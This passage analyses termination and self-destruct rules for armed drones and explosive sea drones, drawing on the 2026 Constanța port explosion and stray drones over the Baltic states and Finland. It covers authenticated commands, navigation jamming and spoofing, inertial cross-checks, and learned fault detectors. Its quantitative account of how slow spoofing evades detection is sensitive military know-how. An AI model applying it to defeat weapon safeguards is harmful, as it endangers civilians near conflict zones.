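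The officials were right to act on what they had, since a rocket that nobody can track may be heading anywhere. But the decision process was flawed because it left out the good data that Rocket Lab's own receivers were getting from the same rocket at the same time. The rule against relying on a single tracking source therefore has to cover everything between the vehicle and the person deciding, including the ground equipment and its settings.

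### When an enemy causes the silence

An enemy who jams the link decides when the outage ends, so statistics about harmless outages do not help against jamming. If a weapon destroys itself after 30 seconds of silence, the enemy can trigger this by jamming the link for 31 seconds. If the designer extends the timer to ten minutes, the enemy can jam for longer or over a wider area.

Suppose 100 armed drones fly at 50 metres a second through a jammed zone 50 kilometres deep. Each loses its control link for about 17 minutes, so a self-destruct timer shorter than that would destroy all of them. If the drones are instead programmed to carry on when the link is lost, the jamming stops none of them, but no operator can stop a drone that develops a dangerous fault on the way. If two drones develop such a fault, the timer destroys 98 healthy drones to stop two faulty ones. Under the rule used for setting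 thresholds, this is worthwhile only if a missed termination does at least 49 times as much harm as a false one.

Other actions have similar weaknesses. If drones that lose the link return to base, the enemy can turn back a whole attack with a jammer. If they circle until the link returns, the enemy can hold them in place until they run out of fuel or its gunners shoot them down. If they disarm, the enemy can protect a target by jamming them.

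A designer can reduce what the enemy gains from jamming the control link by requiring a second sign of trouble before a drone ends its flight, such as a position outside its corridor. The 98 healthy drones then carry on, and the two faulty ones come down if their own sensors can detect the fault. This works less well when the enemy also jams satellite navigation.

The rule can also depend on location. Continuing the mission may be acceptable over open sea or enemy-held ground but indefensible within reach of a neutral coast.

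### The boat in Constanța

On 5 June 2026 a Ukrainian explosive boat blew up in Constanța, Romania's largest port. The fullest official account is a statement from the Romanian defence ministry (Ministerul Apărării Naționale, *Comunicat de presă*, 2026), which includes Ukraine's answers to 14 questions from the minister, Radu Miruță.

Ukraine confirmed that it lost contact with four Sargan-3000 boats on the afternoon of 4 June, near Sevastopol and about 250 kilometres from the Romanian coast. The boats were heading for the eastern Black Sea. Ukrainian forces could not reconnect and had no control over where the boats went. Ukraine said the most likely cause was Russian electronic warfare and described the incident as isolated.

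Libertatea's *Ucraina a răspuns la întrebările României despre explozia dronei la Constanța* (2026), a Romanian newspaper report, presents the ministry's July account alongside the government's June chronology. The two match on the main events but differ on some of the times.

| Event on 5 June | June account | July account |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a floating object in the port | 06:20 | 06:20 |
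| Ukraine's warning | Around 10:00 | 09:54 |
| Evacuation of the response teams | After 10:25, when a "self-destruct signal" was detected | Immediately after the warning |
| Explosion in the port | 10:28 | 10:27 |
| Report of an explosion just outside the port | No time given | Around 11:00 |
| Report of two explosions far offshore | 10:45 | Around 13:00 |
| End of the emergency | 14:35 | 14:35 |

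Nobody was hurt in the explosion. MarineLink's *Maritime Drone Self-Detonates in Constanta Port* (2026), a Reuters report, places it about 500 metres from an oil terminal. Miruță said a boat of this type can carry up to 300 kilograms of explosive. Authorities sent the first public alert at 11:21, nearly an hour after the explosion, and cleared more than 1,300 people from beaches in case other boats were on their way.

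How much warning Romania had is disputed. According to the July times, Ukraine's message came 33 minutes before the explosion. Mediafax's *Radu Miruță, după incidentul din Portul Constanța* reports that the minister said on the day that the message had allowed crews to withdraw 10 to 15 minutes beforehand, and that he did not know why Ukraine had not sent it at six. Marica's *Constanța Port drone explosion* reports that a Ukrainian foreign ministry spokesperson said the navy had told Romania "in a timely manner". That is hard to accept now that Ukraine has confirmed losing the boats the previous afternoon, which means Romania had no warning for at least 15 hours that four armed boats were loose in the Black Sea.

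### What happened to the other three

Both governments say all four boats exploded. WPXI's *A Ukrainian maritime drone explodes at a Romanian Black Sea port* quotes the Romanian government as saying that two of the other three exploded offshore and one outside the port. Miruță said the offshore explosions were about 145 kilometres east of Constanța and the third was nearer, but he gave no distance for it.

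The reports differ mainly on when the offshore boats exploded. In the June chronology, a merchant ship reported two explosions at 10:45, but in the July account the coast guard heard about them from merchant ships at around 13:00. The later time may be when the message reached the coast guard. If the boats exploded by 10:45, at least three of the four went off within about 20 minutes of one another, which would suggest that they shared a programmed time. If they exploded closer to 13:00, they probably had different programmed times.

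### How the boat reached the port and why it exploded

The boat's engine must have been running for much of the way, although Ukraine's navy said that the boat drifted towards the coast. The boat covered at least 250 kilometres in the 12 to 18 hours between the afternoon of 4 June and 06:20 the next morning. That is an average of 7 to 11 knots, and currents in the Black Sea seldom exceed about two knots.

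The boat also ended up far to the west, though it would have continued east if it had kept its last heading. A stored instruction to return, a false position or damaged steering could each explain this, but no public evidence shows which did. The Maritime Executive's *Mystery Surrounds Drone Explosion in Port of Constanta* (2026) adds that the boat lay about three nautical miles inside the harbour entrance, tangled in a floating pollution barrier. To get there, it had passed through a channel about 240 metres wide and then an 18-metre gap.

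Jamming near Sevastopol does not fully explain the long silence either, because the boat carried a satellite terminal and several antennas and should have been able to reconnect once out of the jammer's range. The jamming may have damaged its equipment or left it needing a restart, or its software may have stopped retrying the connection.

Ukraine gave Romania the programmed detonation times for the four boats and said that it could not cancel the command without a link. This suggests that the trigger was a timer that an operator could have stopped, not a sensor that detected the port. It is unclear whether the timer started at launch, started when the link failed, or was set for a fixed time of day. The "self-destruct signal" that Romanian authorities detected at 10:25 is also unexplained. If it was a radio command, it would contradict Ukraine's statement that it had no contact with the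 boats.

The mechanism seems to have worked as a timer, because no live boat remained for anyone to find. By contrast, an explosive sea drone that Greece identified as Ukrainian-built had turned up off a Greek island a month earlier with its charge still aboard, according to WPXI. But the mechanism left these boats armed for 16 to 22 hours after Ukraine lost control, compared with the one hour that the Hague rule allows a drifting mine.

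A time limit based on distance would have been much shorter. To stay 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) from the coast, the boats could travel no more than 228 kilometres towards it. At 20 knots that takes just over six hours, so a six-hour timer would have destroyed them in open water. However, a boat able to finish its mission without a control link would also have to do so within six hours, and reaching a target 350 kilometres away would take more than nine.

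### Romania's request

After the explosion, Romania asked for a rule based on location. In June, Miruță told Romanian television that he wanted every Ukrainian naval drone to blow itself up if it strayed into Romania's territorial waters. Digi24's *Radu Miruță vrea să le ceară ucrainenilor ca dronele marine să se* quotes him as saying that the drone should make this decision itself, with the function built in from launch. He made the request official in July, and its terms have varied.

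| Version | Where the boat should explode | Distance from the coast |
|---|---|---|
| June, in Digi24 | At the edge of territorial waters | 12 nautical miles |
| June, in the Kyiv Independent | 12 nautical miles before territorial waters | 24 nautical miles |
| 3 July, official request | In a safe area outside Romania's "zones of interest" | Not stated |
| 13 July, in Mediafax | At the 12-mile line, if no ship or critical infrastructure is near | 12 nautical miles |

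The June versions probably differ because of how Miruță's remarks were reported. He mentioned both territorial waters, which extend 12 nautical miles from the coast, and a distance of 12 miles. Orlova (2026), in *Romania Pushes for Self-Destruct Protocol for Ukrainian Naval Drones*, took him to mean 12 miles from the coast, whereas Kyiv Independent's *Romania wants Ukrainian naval drones to self-detonate when nearing its territorial waters* added the two distances. A programmer would have to choose one reading to enter the line as coordinates.

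The July versions differ in substance. On 3 July, the ministry asked for boats to explode outside Romania's zones of interest, and those zones could include waters far beyond the 12-mile line. Before that month's NATO summit in Turkey, Miruță again described the trigger as entry into territorial waters, according to Haqqin.az's *Самоуничтожающиеся дроны*. *Radu Miruță* (Moldovan, 2026) then reported the 13 July version, which includes a check for ships and infrastructure.

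That check matters for offshore sites such as Romania's Neptun Deep gas project, which lies well outside territorial waters. Libertatea's *O dronă marină a fost distrusă de un F-16* reports that an explosive sea drone later came within a few hundred metres of it while several hundred people were working there. A Romanian fighter destroyed the drone with its cannon. The ministry put the platform about 80 nautical miles (148 kilometres) east of Constanța, and two of the boats lost in June had exploded about 145 kilometres east of the city. Both figures are approximate, and the boats may have been far to the north or south of the platform, but a timer could as easily have set them off beside it.

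The check makes the logic harder to build. A stored map can mark platforms and harbours but not moving ships. Merchant ships broadcast their positions by radio, and the boat could receive these signals without a link to its operator, but many small fishing boats do not broadcast theirs. The designer must also decide what the boat does when a ship is near. If it delays the explosion and keeps going at 20 knots, it reaches the coast in 36 minutes. Stopping the engine at the line and exploding once the area is clear would be better, provided the boat's position reading is correct.

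Apart from that, Ukraine would lose little under the rule, because a boat that has lost its link and is approaching Romania has almost certainly failed in its mission. In June, NV's *Бухарест хоче, аби українські морські дрони самознищувалися у разі наближення* (2026) reported that Ukraine had not commented on the idea. Ukraine's July answers, as Romania published them, address the incident but not the request, and Ukraine is not publicly known to have accepted or refused it. The two navies agreed on procedures for warning each other, and Romania asked for a permanent technical channel. By the time of the Neptun Deep case, a direct channel was working, and Ukraine used it to confirm that the drone was not Ukrainian. If such a channel had existed on 4 June, Romania might have had a night to look for the boats.

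### Authenticated commands

If the link to Constanța had worked, Ukraine could have cancelled the explosion, but anyone able to imitate Ukraine's signals could also have cancelled it or set it off early. A receiver that accepts such commands therefore needs authentication, a way to check that each command comes from someone entitled to send it.

American ranges long relied partly on powerful transmitters to protect the command link, so that any interfering signal would have to be stronger still. The Range Commanders Council's *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study* (2002) describes receivers that respond to set sequences of audio tones and stay locked on the strongest signal. Protection is good near the range's transmitter but weakens with distance, and a combat weapon may fly closer to the enemy's transmitters than to its own side's.

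The tone sequences added secrecy. For the most sensitive flights, the National Security Agency assigned them, and staff loaded them directly into the receiver and the ground equipment. Before launch, they tested the radio with a harmless command and never sent the real ones over the air. For other flights, the local safety office chose the tones, and crews could transmit them during checks. A fixed sequence is vulnerable because anyone who records it can replay it.

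The study proposed replacing the tones with an encrypted digital message. Its main part has 64 bits, of which 40 identify the range, the transmitter and the vehicle. A random guess would match those 40 about once in a trillion tries. Another 12 bits hold a counter, which lets the receiver reject a number it has already accepted, so replaying a recorded message has no effect. The proposal used triple DES encryption, which the US government has since retired, but newer methods can replace it.

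The vehicle's identity matters even when no enemy is involved, because several drones may be in the air at once. One of the study's requirements was that a command meant for a failing drone must not bring down the others.

Heartbeat signals need the same protection as commands. If a receiver treats any steady signal as a heartbeat, a stray transmission could keep the lost-link timer from starting, and a vehicle that should come down would fly on. Commands to cancel or disarm also need protection, but this can leave a neighbouring country unable to disarm a weapon that strays into its territory. Romanian specialists spent hours near a boat that they had no means of disarming by radio. Ukraine could have given them a code that worked only for that boat and for one day, assuming the boat could still receive it.

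Authentication can also cause missed terminations. If someone loads the wrong key, the receiver will reject the range officer's genuine command as if it were forged. A radio test with a separate test code may not reveal the mistake, so the crew has to verify the real key another way, such as over a cable, before launch.

If a weapon is programmed to destroy itself when it loses its control link, an enemy who cannot forge the termination command can still trigger it by jamming the heartbeat signal until the timer runs out. Encrypting the command therefore gives much less protection. A designer who wants to protect against both forgery and jamming has to accept that the weapon will sometimes keep flying without contact, and must rely on the weapon's own sensors to detect when it should stop.

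## When the navigation signal is jammed or false

A weapon that has lost contact must detect its own deviations, usually relying mainly on a satellite navigation receiver. The receiver calculates its position from faint signals sent by satellites about 20,000 kilometres up, so a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. Jamming leaves the receiver with no usable signal, while spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine, so it calculates the wrong position.

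### No position or a wrong one

A jammed receiver stops reporting a position or marks its output as invalid. A geofence, or boundary rule, then has no valid position to test, but the termination unit can detect the loss and apply the green-time rule.

In combat, jamming can easily last longer than the green time. Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres a second parallel to a neutral border 40 kilometres away, and jamming covers the last 100 kilometres of its route. The green time is about 13 minutes, because the drone could reach the border in that time if it turned directly toward it, but it needs 33 minutes to reach its target. A strict green-time rule would end every such flight, so the enemy could protect the target with a jammer.

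A spoofed receiver keeps reporting valid positions, so the green-time rule never starts.

| True position | Reported position | Result of a geofence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the boundary | Inside | Flight continues, correctly |
| Inside | Outside | False termination |
| Outside | Inside | Missed termination |
| Outside | Outside | Correct termination |

With only one receiver, the unit gets the same data in the first and third rows, and the same data in the second and fourth.

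The autopilot makes missed terminations more likely because it usually steers by the same receiver that the termination logic uses. If the reported position shifts five kilometres east of the true one, the autopilot turns west until the reported position is back on the planned route. The drone is then five kilometres west of its route, but its data shows it on course, so checks based on boundaries, gates and predicted impact points all fail to detect the deviation.

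A University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys tested this effect on a small helicopter drone at White Sands in June 2012. The false signal indicated that the hovering drone was rising, so the autopilot made it descend until a safety pilot took over. The pilot could see the drone falling, but no rule based on the reported height would have detected this.

Satellite signals also supply the time. The navigation expert Ramsey Faragher says a false date can make a drone's computer restart or shut down in flight, according to *Эксперты выяснили, почему украинские дроны прилетают и взрываются в Латвии* (2026), the Latvian news site BB.lv's summary of a British newspaper report. A false time could also make a self-destruct timer set for a fixed time of day fire immediately or much too late. A designer can avoid this by having the timer count from launch on its own clock.

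Jamming can also put a vehicle off course without supplying a false position. The autopilot falls back on inertial sensors, whose errors accumulate. An uncorrected accelerometer error of a thousandth of g puts the estimated position off by about 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. An autopilot with cheap sensors may therefore do better by holding a heading and an airspeed, but neither shows how far the wind carries the drone. A steady crosswind of ten metres a second moves it 36 kilometres in an hour.

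### The Baltic and Finnish incidents of 2026

In late March 2026, Ukraine was attacking Primorsk and Ust-Luga, two Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland, with long-range drones. On the night of 23 March, one of them came down in the Varėna district of Lithuania after crossing Belarus, according to Military Times. At about 2:30 on 25 March, another drone exploded in the Krāslava region of Latvia, roughly ten minutes after radar detected it. At 3:43, a third hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometres from Ust-Luga. Nobody was injured there, and the plant's output did not change.

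On 29 March two drones crashed near Kouvola in Finland. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Украинские дроны летают все шире* (2026) says a Finnish fighter pilot identified one as a Ukrainian An-196 attack drone but held fire to avoid harming people or property below. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Συναγερμός σε Εσθονία και Λετονία* (2026) says Finnish police found an unexploded warhead. Two more drones crashed in Estonia on 31 March.

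The political consequences grew in May. Rushton reports in *NATO jets shoot down drone over Latvia* that two suspected Ukrainian drones briefly entered Finnish airspace on 3 May. On 7 May two drones flew into Latvia from Russia and hit a fuel depot in Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the border. Höller (2026) reports in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* that they damaged four empty tanks and injured nobody, and that the defence minister lost his job as a result. The prime minister announced her own resignation a week later. On 15 May the authorities in Helsinki told residents to stay indoors and stopped airport traffic for three hours, but they found no drones.

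On 19 May a NATO jet shot down one of the drones over Estonia. Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026) reports that the drone entered from Russia at around noon and that the jet, a Romanian fighter on a training flight, destroyed it with one missile at 12:14. The Estonian military said this happened during heavy Russian electronic warfare, "including GPS spoofing and jamming".

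French fighters shot down a drone over Latvia in June, and NATO jets shot down another there on 14 August. On 24 August, Estonians found debris near Aakre from a drone that nobody had seen arrive. On 1 September, Estonia detected about a dozen drones near its border. *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026) reports that one headed for Narva but turned back towards Russia before crossing, and that another entered the southeast half an hour later.

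The longest known flight of this kind took place on the night of 10 November. Daily Baltic's *NATO jets track drone across Lithuania but cannot shoot it down* (2026) gives the route described by Lithuanian officials. The drone entered from Belarus near Druskininkai at about 23:00, crossed into Poland after five minutes, turned back over Lithuania and flew north past Kaunas. It then passed through Latvia into Estonia, more than 400 kilometres from where it first entered Lithuania. Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) reports that a Lithuanian official suggested bad weather or the danger of firing over the area as possible reasons for the failed interceptions. The drone's origin was unknown at the time, according to UNN's *The Baltic states declared an air raid alert over an unidentified drone*.

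In early December, Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, said 39 Ukrainian drones had entered the country's airspace on 12 days, most recently on 27 November. ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026) lists six that crashed, including the one the Romanian jet destroyed. Most of the others stayed for only minutes.

### Deliberate diversion or side effect

Several governments have confirmed that stray drones were Ukrainian. Estonian and Finnish authorities have reported heavy interference with satellite navigation nearby. Whether Russia meant to send the drones into NATO countries is disputed.

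On 10 May, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said investigations had proved that Russian electronic warfare was deliberately diverting the drones from their targets. Höller called this the strongest public confirmation so far. However, Ukraine has an interest in this explanation, since the other possible causes include Ukrainian mistakes, and the published statement offers no technical evidence. Volodymyr Zelenskyy's later remark that Russia "can pull our drones off their course", reported in ERR News' *Ukraine's Zelenskyy promises to work with Estonia in countering stray drones*, also gives no details.

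The Finnish investigation is better evidence, although it covers only four drones, found in March and April. Police and border guards concluded that strong jamming in the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had put the drones off course. All four carried explosives. UNIAN's *Українських ударні дрони прилетіли у Фінляндію*, a Ukrainian report that cites Reuters, says a prosecutor then closed the case. Jamming and weather could have brought the drones to Finland without anyone steering them there. Kommersant puts the two ports 20 to 50 kilometres from the Estonian and Finnish borders. The ten-metre-a-second crosswind in the earlier example would carry a drone that far in 33 to 83 minutes.

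Estonian officials have given different explanations for the diversions. Jonatan Vseviov, the foreign ministry's top civil servant, blamed "Russian jamming" in Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026), while Ukrainian officials in the same article insisted that the diversions were deliberate. Forsal.pl's Polish report *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO. Sąsiad Rosji traci cierpliwość* quotes the Estonian colonel Kiviselg as saying that Russian air defence activity also played a part and that Estonia had advised Ukraine to choose other routes. By December, according to Fakti.bg's *Over 12 days* (2026), Herem was saying that nobody could prove a cause for each drone. He listed possible causes, including human or technical error in the drone's settings and the electronic or physical effects of Russian air defence. He also said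 that nobody could explain the November flight.

BB.lv relays a more specific account, in which a powerful transmitter in Kaliningrad first blocks the satellite signals and then supplies a false position, making the drone turn west. As retold, the account seems to have the direction wrong. In it, the drone's computer places the drone farther from Russia than it really is, but a drone heading for a target in the east would respond to that error by flying farther east. The mistake may have been introduced in the two retellings, but it is a good reason not to rely on the details.

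The crash sites also do not show whether the drones were scattered by jamming or steered. Estonia counts the drones that reach Estonia, but there is no comparable public list of those that strayed over Russia or fell into the sea. If jamming scatters drones in all directions, some will still cross a border 20 kilometres away. Telling the two explanations apart would require the tracks of all the drones, including those that missed their targets inside Russia.

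The designer of a termination rule needs to know the type of interference more than the motive for it. Russia could spoof signals purely to protect a port, or jam them in the hope that drones would drift into Estonia. Whatever the motive, a jammed drone can detect that its position data has stopped, while a spoofed drone needs another measurement to detect the error.

### Termination logic on the stray drones

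No public evidence shows whether any of these drones carried termination logic. The closest statement came in May, when Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, said Ukraine could build in "kill switches" that destroy a deviating drone "remotely and automatically" (ERR News, *Estonia expects Ukraine to improve drone control after airspace breaches*, 2026). He did not say that the stray drones had such switches. "Remotely and automatically" combines a command system, which needs a working link, with an onboard rule, which needs a correct position.

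The wreckage does not make clear whether a drone had termination logic or whether that logic worked. A drone found with an unexploded warhead may have had no termination logic, a geofence that failed to trigger because the drone had a false position, or logic that disarmed the warhead and left the explosive in place. The explosion in Krāslava could have come from a self-destruct device or an ordinary impact fuze. Herem said the surviving parts found in Estonia were not enough to tell even whether Ukraine had planned the routes through Estonian airspace.

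The more rarely drones stray, the more sound drones such logic would destroy for each stray one it stops. Finland's armed forces estimated that Ukraine sent about 2,500 drones towards the eastern Gulf of Finland in one week of March, according to Forsal.pl. If 1% of them strayed across a border, and a new rule stopped all of these but wrongly destroyed 1% of the rest, Ukraine would lose about 25 sound drones to stop 25 stray ones. That may be worthwhile after Rēzekne, but a rule with a 10% false-termination rate would destroy almost 250 sound drones, and Ukraine might reasonably refuse it.

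The alternative is for the neighbouring country to shoot the drones down, as an American fighter did with the runaway Reaper over Afghanistan. Herem said this is difficult because Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, guns cannot fire where the shells would land on people, and Estonia avoids firing towards Russia. Keeping its existing air defences ready around the clock would take more than 1,000 people.

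### Checking the position against other sensors

The simplest way for an onboard unit to detect a false position is to check whether the reported position moves faster than the drone can fly. If it moves 30 kilometres in one second, the receiver is wrong. This check detects only sudden jumps, so designers add sensors that estimate the position without satellites, and the unit compares the two positions.

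Inertial sensors are the usual choice for checking satellite positions, but the computer has to keep their estimate separate from the satellite data. Many autopilots continually correct the inertial estimate with satellite fixes. This is sensible in normal flight, but a false position that moves slowly will shift the inertial estimate with it, so the two will still match. Hansen and Blanke froze the estimates in their airspeed monitor to prevent a similar problem.

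Visual navigation uses a camera in one of two ways. The computer can track how the ground moves from frame to frame, which gives speed and direction but accumulates error. An error of 1% of the distance flown would be ten kilometres after 1,000 kilometres. It can also match the view to stored aerial images, which gives a fresh position each time, so errors don't build up. Cloud, darkness and snow make matching harder, and the drones that reached Latvia and Estonia in March arrived in the middle of the night. A thermal camera helps in the dark but not in thick cloud. Open water has almost nothing to match.

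Terrain navigation compares the shape of the ground with a stored map. A radar altimeter measures the drone's height above the ground, and a pressure sensor gives its approximate height above sea level. Subtracting the first from the second gives the height of the ground. A single value of 110 metres could fit thousands of places, but a sequence such as 60, 75, 110 and 90 metres at one-kilometre intervals fits far fewer. Cruise missiles have navigated this way for decades. The method works at night and through cloud, but not over the sea or a flat plain, where the height of the surface does not vary enough to identify a position.

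Authenticated signals reduce the need for these checks, although they do not prevent jamming. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have offered a service that lets civil receivers verify the navigation message, and American military receivers can use encrypted signals.

When two sources disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. The American range standard requires termination if either valid source shows a violation, which is reasonable where the range controls the airspace. In combat, an enemy could exploit that rule to bring down a weapon by making its receiver report a position outside the boundary. If both sources must show a violation, a false position inside the boundary can prevent a necessary termination. A third source can break the tie. For example, a drone that flies over both land and sea might use terrain matching before it reaches the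 coast and inertial sensors after that.

### One nautical mile an hour

The inertial check becomes less reliable during a flight because the inertial system's own error grows. Suppose its position error grows by up to one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) an hour, which is good performance for a small vehicle. After five hours, a genuine satellite position and the position from a working inertial system can be five nautical miles apart. The unit has to tolerate that disagreement or it will reject good satellite data. A false position that drifts away from the true one by less than a nautical mile an hour therefore passes the check throughout the flight.

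The designer should at least let the limit grow with time. With a fixed limit of five miles, the system would accept a false position that jumped by five miles in the first minute, when the inertial estimate was still almost perfect.

Waiting longer for confirmation does not help distinguish a slow false drift in the navigation signal from inertial drift. Persistence rules and cumulative sums work when a fault lasts and the noise comes and goes, but inertial drift also lasts, often in the same direction for hours.

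The check also limits only the difference between the inertial and satellite positions, and the true error can be larger. If the inertial estimate has drifted five miles west and the false satellite position is ten miles west of the drone, the two are only five miles apart, and the unit would accept a satellite position with twice the error that the limit seems to allow.

Manufacturers often quote inertial drift as a median, which makes the problem worse. If the median drift is one mile an hour, half of all healthy systems will be more than five miles off after five hours. The table below shows the resulting trade-off. It assumes that inertial errors are Gaussian in each horizontal direction and that the satellite position is accurate unless someone is spoofing it.

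| Limit after five hours | False alarms with an honest signal | Detected if the false position is 5 miles out | 10 miles out | 15 miles out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 miles | 50% | 70% | 93% | Over 99% |
| 10 miles | 6% | 20% | 59% | 91% |
| 15 miles | 0.2% | 2% | 16% | 56% |

A designer who wants no more than one false alarm in 500 flights must set the limit at 15 miles, and the check will then miss five out of six false positions that are ten miles off. A detector that catches every sudden 50-mile jump may miss almost all slow drifts, so when a supplier claims a detection rate for spoofing, there is good reason to ask how large the false offset was.

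Regular fixes from a camera or terrain map make a false position much easier to detect. If the drone gets one accurate fix an hour, the inertial error restarts near zero each time. The 15-mile limit can then shrink to three miles just before each fix, with the same 0.2% chance of a false alarm per hour, or about 1% over the five hours. To go undetected, the false position has to stay within a few miles of the true one. These fixes require the drone to be over ground that its sensors can recognise.

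### A self-destruct line 12 miles offshore

The same arithmetic applies to Romania's request that stray Ukrainian boats destroy themselves before they get close to its coast. Suppose a boat explodes when its satellite receiver reports a position 12 nautical miles from the coast, and inertial drift never exceeds one mile an hour.

| Hours since the last trusted position | Disagreement the check must allow | Closest to the coast the boat could be, if the inertial estimate is accurate | Closest, if the inertial estimate is also wrong |
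|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mile | 11 miles | 10 miles |
| 5 | 5 miles | 7 miles | 2 miles |
| 6 | 6 miles | 6 miles | On the shore |
| 12 | 12 miles | On the shore | On the shore |

After five hours, a false position that places the boat too far out to sea could let it come within two miles of the beach before it exploded. An error in the other direction would make it explode up to 22 miles out, which is harmless to Romania, but Ukraine would lose a boat that may still have been useful. The boats lost in June stayed armed for 16 to 22 hours after Ukraine lost contact. By then, a check based on this inertial system would have had to allow a disagreement of 16 to 22 miles, more than the whole width of the zone the line is meant to protect.

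One solution is to move the line outwards as the inertial error grows. The boat would explode when its inertial position is 12 miles from the coast plus one mile for each hour since its last trusted position, so at 17 miles after five hours and 28 after 16. As long as the drift stays below a mile an hour, the boat will be at least 12 miles out when it explodes, whatever the satellite receiver reports. But a cheap inertial unit on a small boat that slams into waves all night could drift much faster.

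A moving line also works only where the water is wide enough. The Gulf of Finland is about 43 nautical miles wide between Helsinki and Tallinn, so lines 12 miles from each shore leave a 19-mile strip in the middle. After five hours, the margins on both sides reduce the strip to nine miles. After ten hours the strip is gone, and a boat following the rule would destroy itself even in the middle of the gulf.

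Other sensors could help near a coast. A camera one metre above the water has a horizon less than four kilometres away, but in clear weather it could see the top of a 50-metre building from about 29 kilometres, just outside the 12-mile line. The boat could treat a row of lights ahead as evidence of land even if its receiver gave a position in open sea. Fog would hide the lights, and a passing cruise ship might look like a town. An echo sounder works in fog, but the seabed off Romania slopes so gently that depth gives only a rough idea of the distance to shore.

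## Detecting faults with learned models

The checks described so far use quantities that a designer picked in advance, such as a pitch rate or the distance between two position estimates. Some faults never push any one quantity past its limit. *UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026) gives the example of a drone that climbs while its thrust is falling. Each reading is normal alone, but the two together make no physical sense. A programmer could write a rule for that pair, but a drone that records 30 quantities has 435 pairs, and many of the relationships change between take-off, cruise and landing.

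A learned detector identifies faults using a model of normal behaviour fitted to recorded data. Engineers still choose the data, the type of model and the limit at which the detector triggers.

### Three kinds of learned detector

A classifier is the most direct kind of learned fault detector. Engineers record flights with known faults, cut the recordings into short windows, and label each window as healthy or with the name of the fault. They then adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. In flight, the model takes the latest window of data and outputs a probability for each label.

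In *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction*, Sarker, Dabaghian and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on one-second windows of 18 quantities for a six-rotor drone, including the speed of each rotor. They then flew the drone with the tips broken off some blades. The network identified damaged rotors with over 99% accuracy, and about 96% of its damage estimates were correct to within 1%. Knowing which part has failed helps the decision logic choose a response. But broken blades are the only faults in the training data, so the network might class a failing battery as a broken blade or as healthy flight.

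The second kind is a model of normal flight, which needs only healthy recordings for training. It predicts the next reading from the last few seconds of data, and the size of the prediction error is the score. This is a residual test with a fitted model in place of equations. A common variant compresses a window of data and then tries to reconstruct it, and the reconstruction is poor if the window is unlike anything in the healthy recordings. *Unsupervised Maneuver-Aware Acoustic Fault Detection for Autonomous Drones* (2026) applies this variant to the sound of a drone's motors and propellers. The method detected 90.7% of faulty segments but also flagged 29.6% of healthy ones.

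Clustering and one-class methods treat each reading as a point in a space with one dimension per measured quantity, and check whether a new point lies close to the healthy ones. K-means sorts the healthy points into groups and measures how far the new point is from the nearest group's centre. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the healthy points. The local outlier factor compares how densely points are packed around the new point and around its neighbours, so it can flag a point in the gap between two dense groups. These methods can work with a few hundred readings, but their basic forms ignore the order of the readings.

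### The threshold returns

All of these models output a number, so someone has to set the threshold that triggers termination. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* includes a test of an earlier detector, DronLomaly, which predicts a drone's readings with a neural network and flags a reading when the prediction error exceeds a chosen number of standard deviations. The table shows the share of readings it flagged at three thresholds.

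| Limit | Healthy flight | Very strong wind | Weak actuator | Crash after engine shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 37.8% | 83.5% | 36.6% | 94.5% |
| 2.5σ | 17.8% | 5.3% | 33.4% | 25.8% |
| 3σ | 13.0% | 4.6% | 15.7% | 5.3% |

With a 3σ limit, the detector flagged a larger share of healthy readings than of readings from a crashing drone. If its errors had been Gaussian, 0.27% of healthy readings would have crossed that limit, but the actual share was nearly 50 times as high. The healthy flights followed new, randomly chosen routes, so the network may have learned the route it trained on instead of how the drone flies.

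Published comparisons often rank detectors by a measure averaged over every possible limit, which can hide this problem. In *TGTV* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), two detectors scored almost the same on such a measure, 0.976 and 0.972, but at the limits actually used, one detected 90% of the faulty windows and the other 80%. A termination unit has only one limit at any moment, so its designer needs the error rates at that limit.

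One way to choose the limit is the peaks-over-threshold method. The designer collects scores from healthy flights, fits a curve to the highest ones and extends the curve to estimate how often a healthy score would exceed any given limit. *Diffuse to Detect* (Gong, Du and You, 2025) uses this method to set a limit that one healthy score in 1,000 should exceed. If a detector produces 50 scores a second, that limit allows about 30 false alarms in a ten-minute flight.

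The designer therefore also needs a persistence rule, and the earlier warning about correlated readings applies especially here. Wang and colleagues use four-second windows that start every half-second, so each window shares seven-eighths of its data with the next. A single gust appears in eight windows in a row, so requiring three consecutive high scores would do little to filter it out.

### Mined rules and five voting models

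*Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* combines learned models with rules that people can read. It first divides a flight into initialisation, take-off, mission, return and landing, because normal values differ between these phases. For example, the throttle should be at zero during initialisation but not during take-off.

Software then mines the rules from flight logs. It records the range of each quantity in each phase and uses the Apriori algorithm to find combinations that often occur together. A candidate rule only has to hold for 99% of the readings. For example, if the throttle stays between 0 and 80 except for a single reading of 80.12, the team can check that the exception is harmless and widen the range. Industry experts helped add rules that the logs did not contain. In trials with real drones, the slowest normal response to an operator's command took about two seconds, so a longer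 delay counts as an anomaly. The finished set has 44 rules.

Five models check each reading for faults that the rules miss. They are k-means, a support vector machine, the local outlier factor, DBSCAN and OPTICS. The last two group densely packed points and treat isolated points as outliers. An alarm goes off if a rule is broken or at least three models flag the same reading.

| Rules | Majority of the models | Result |
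|---|---|---|
| At least one broken | Anomaly | Anomaly |
| None broken | Anomaly | Anomaly |
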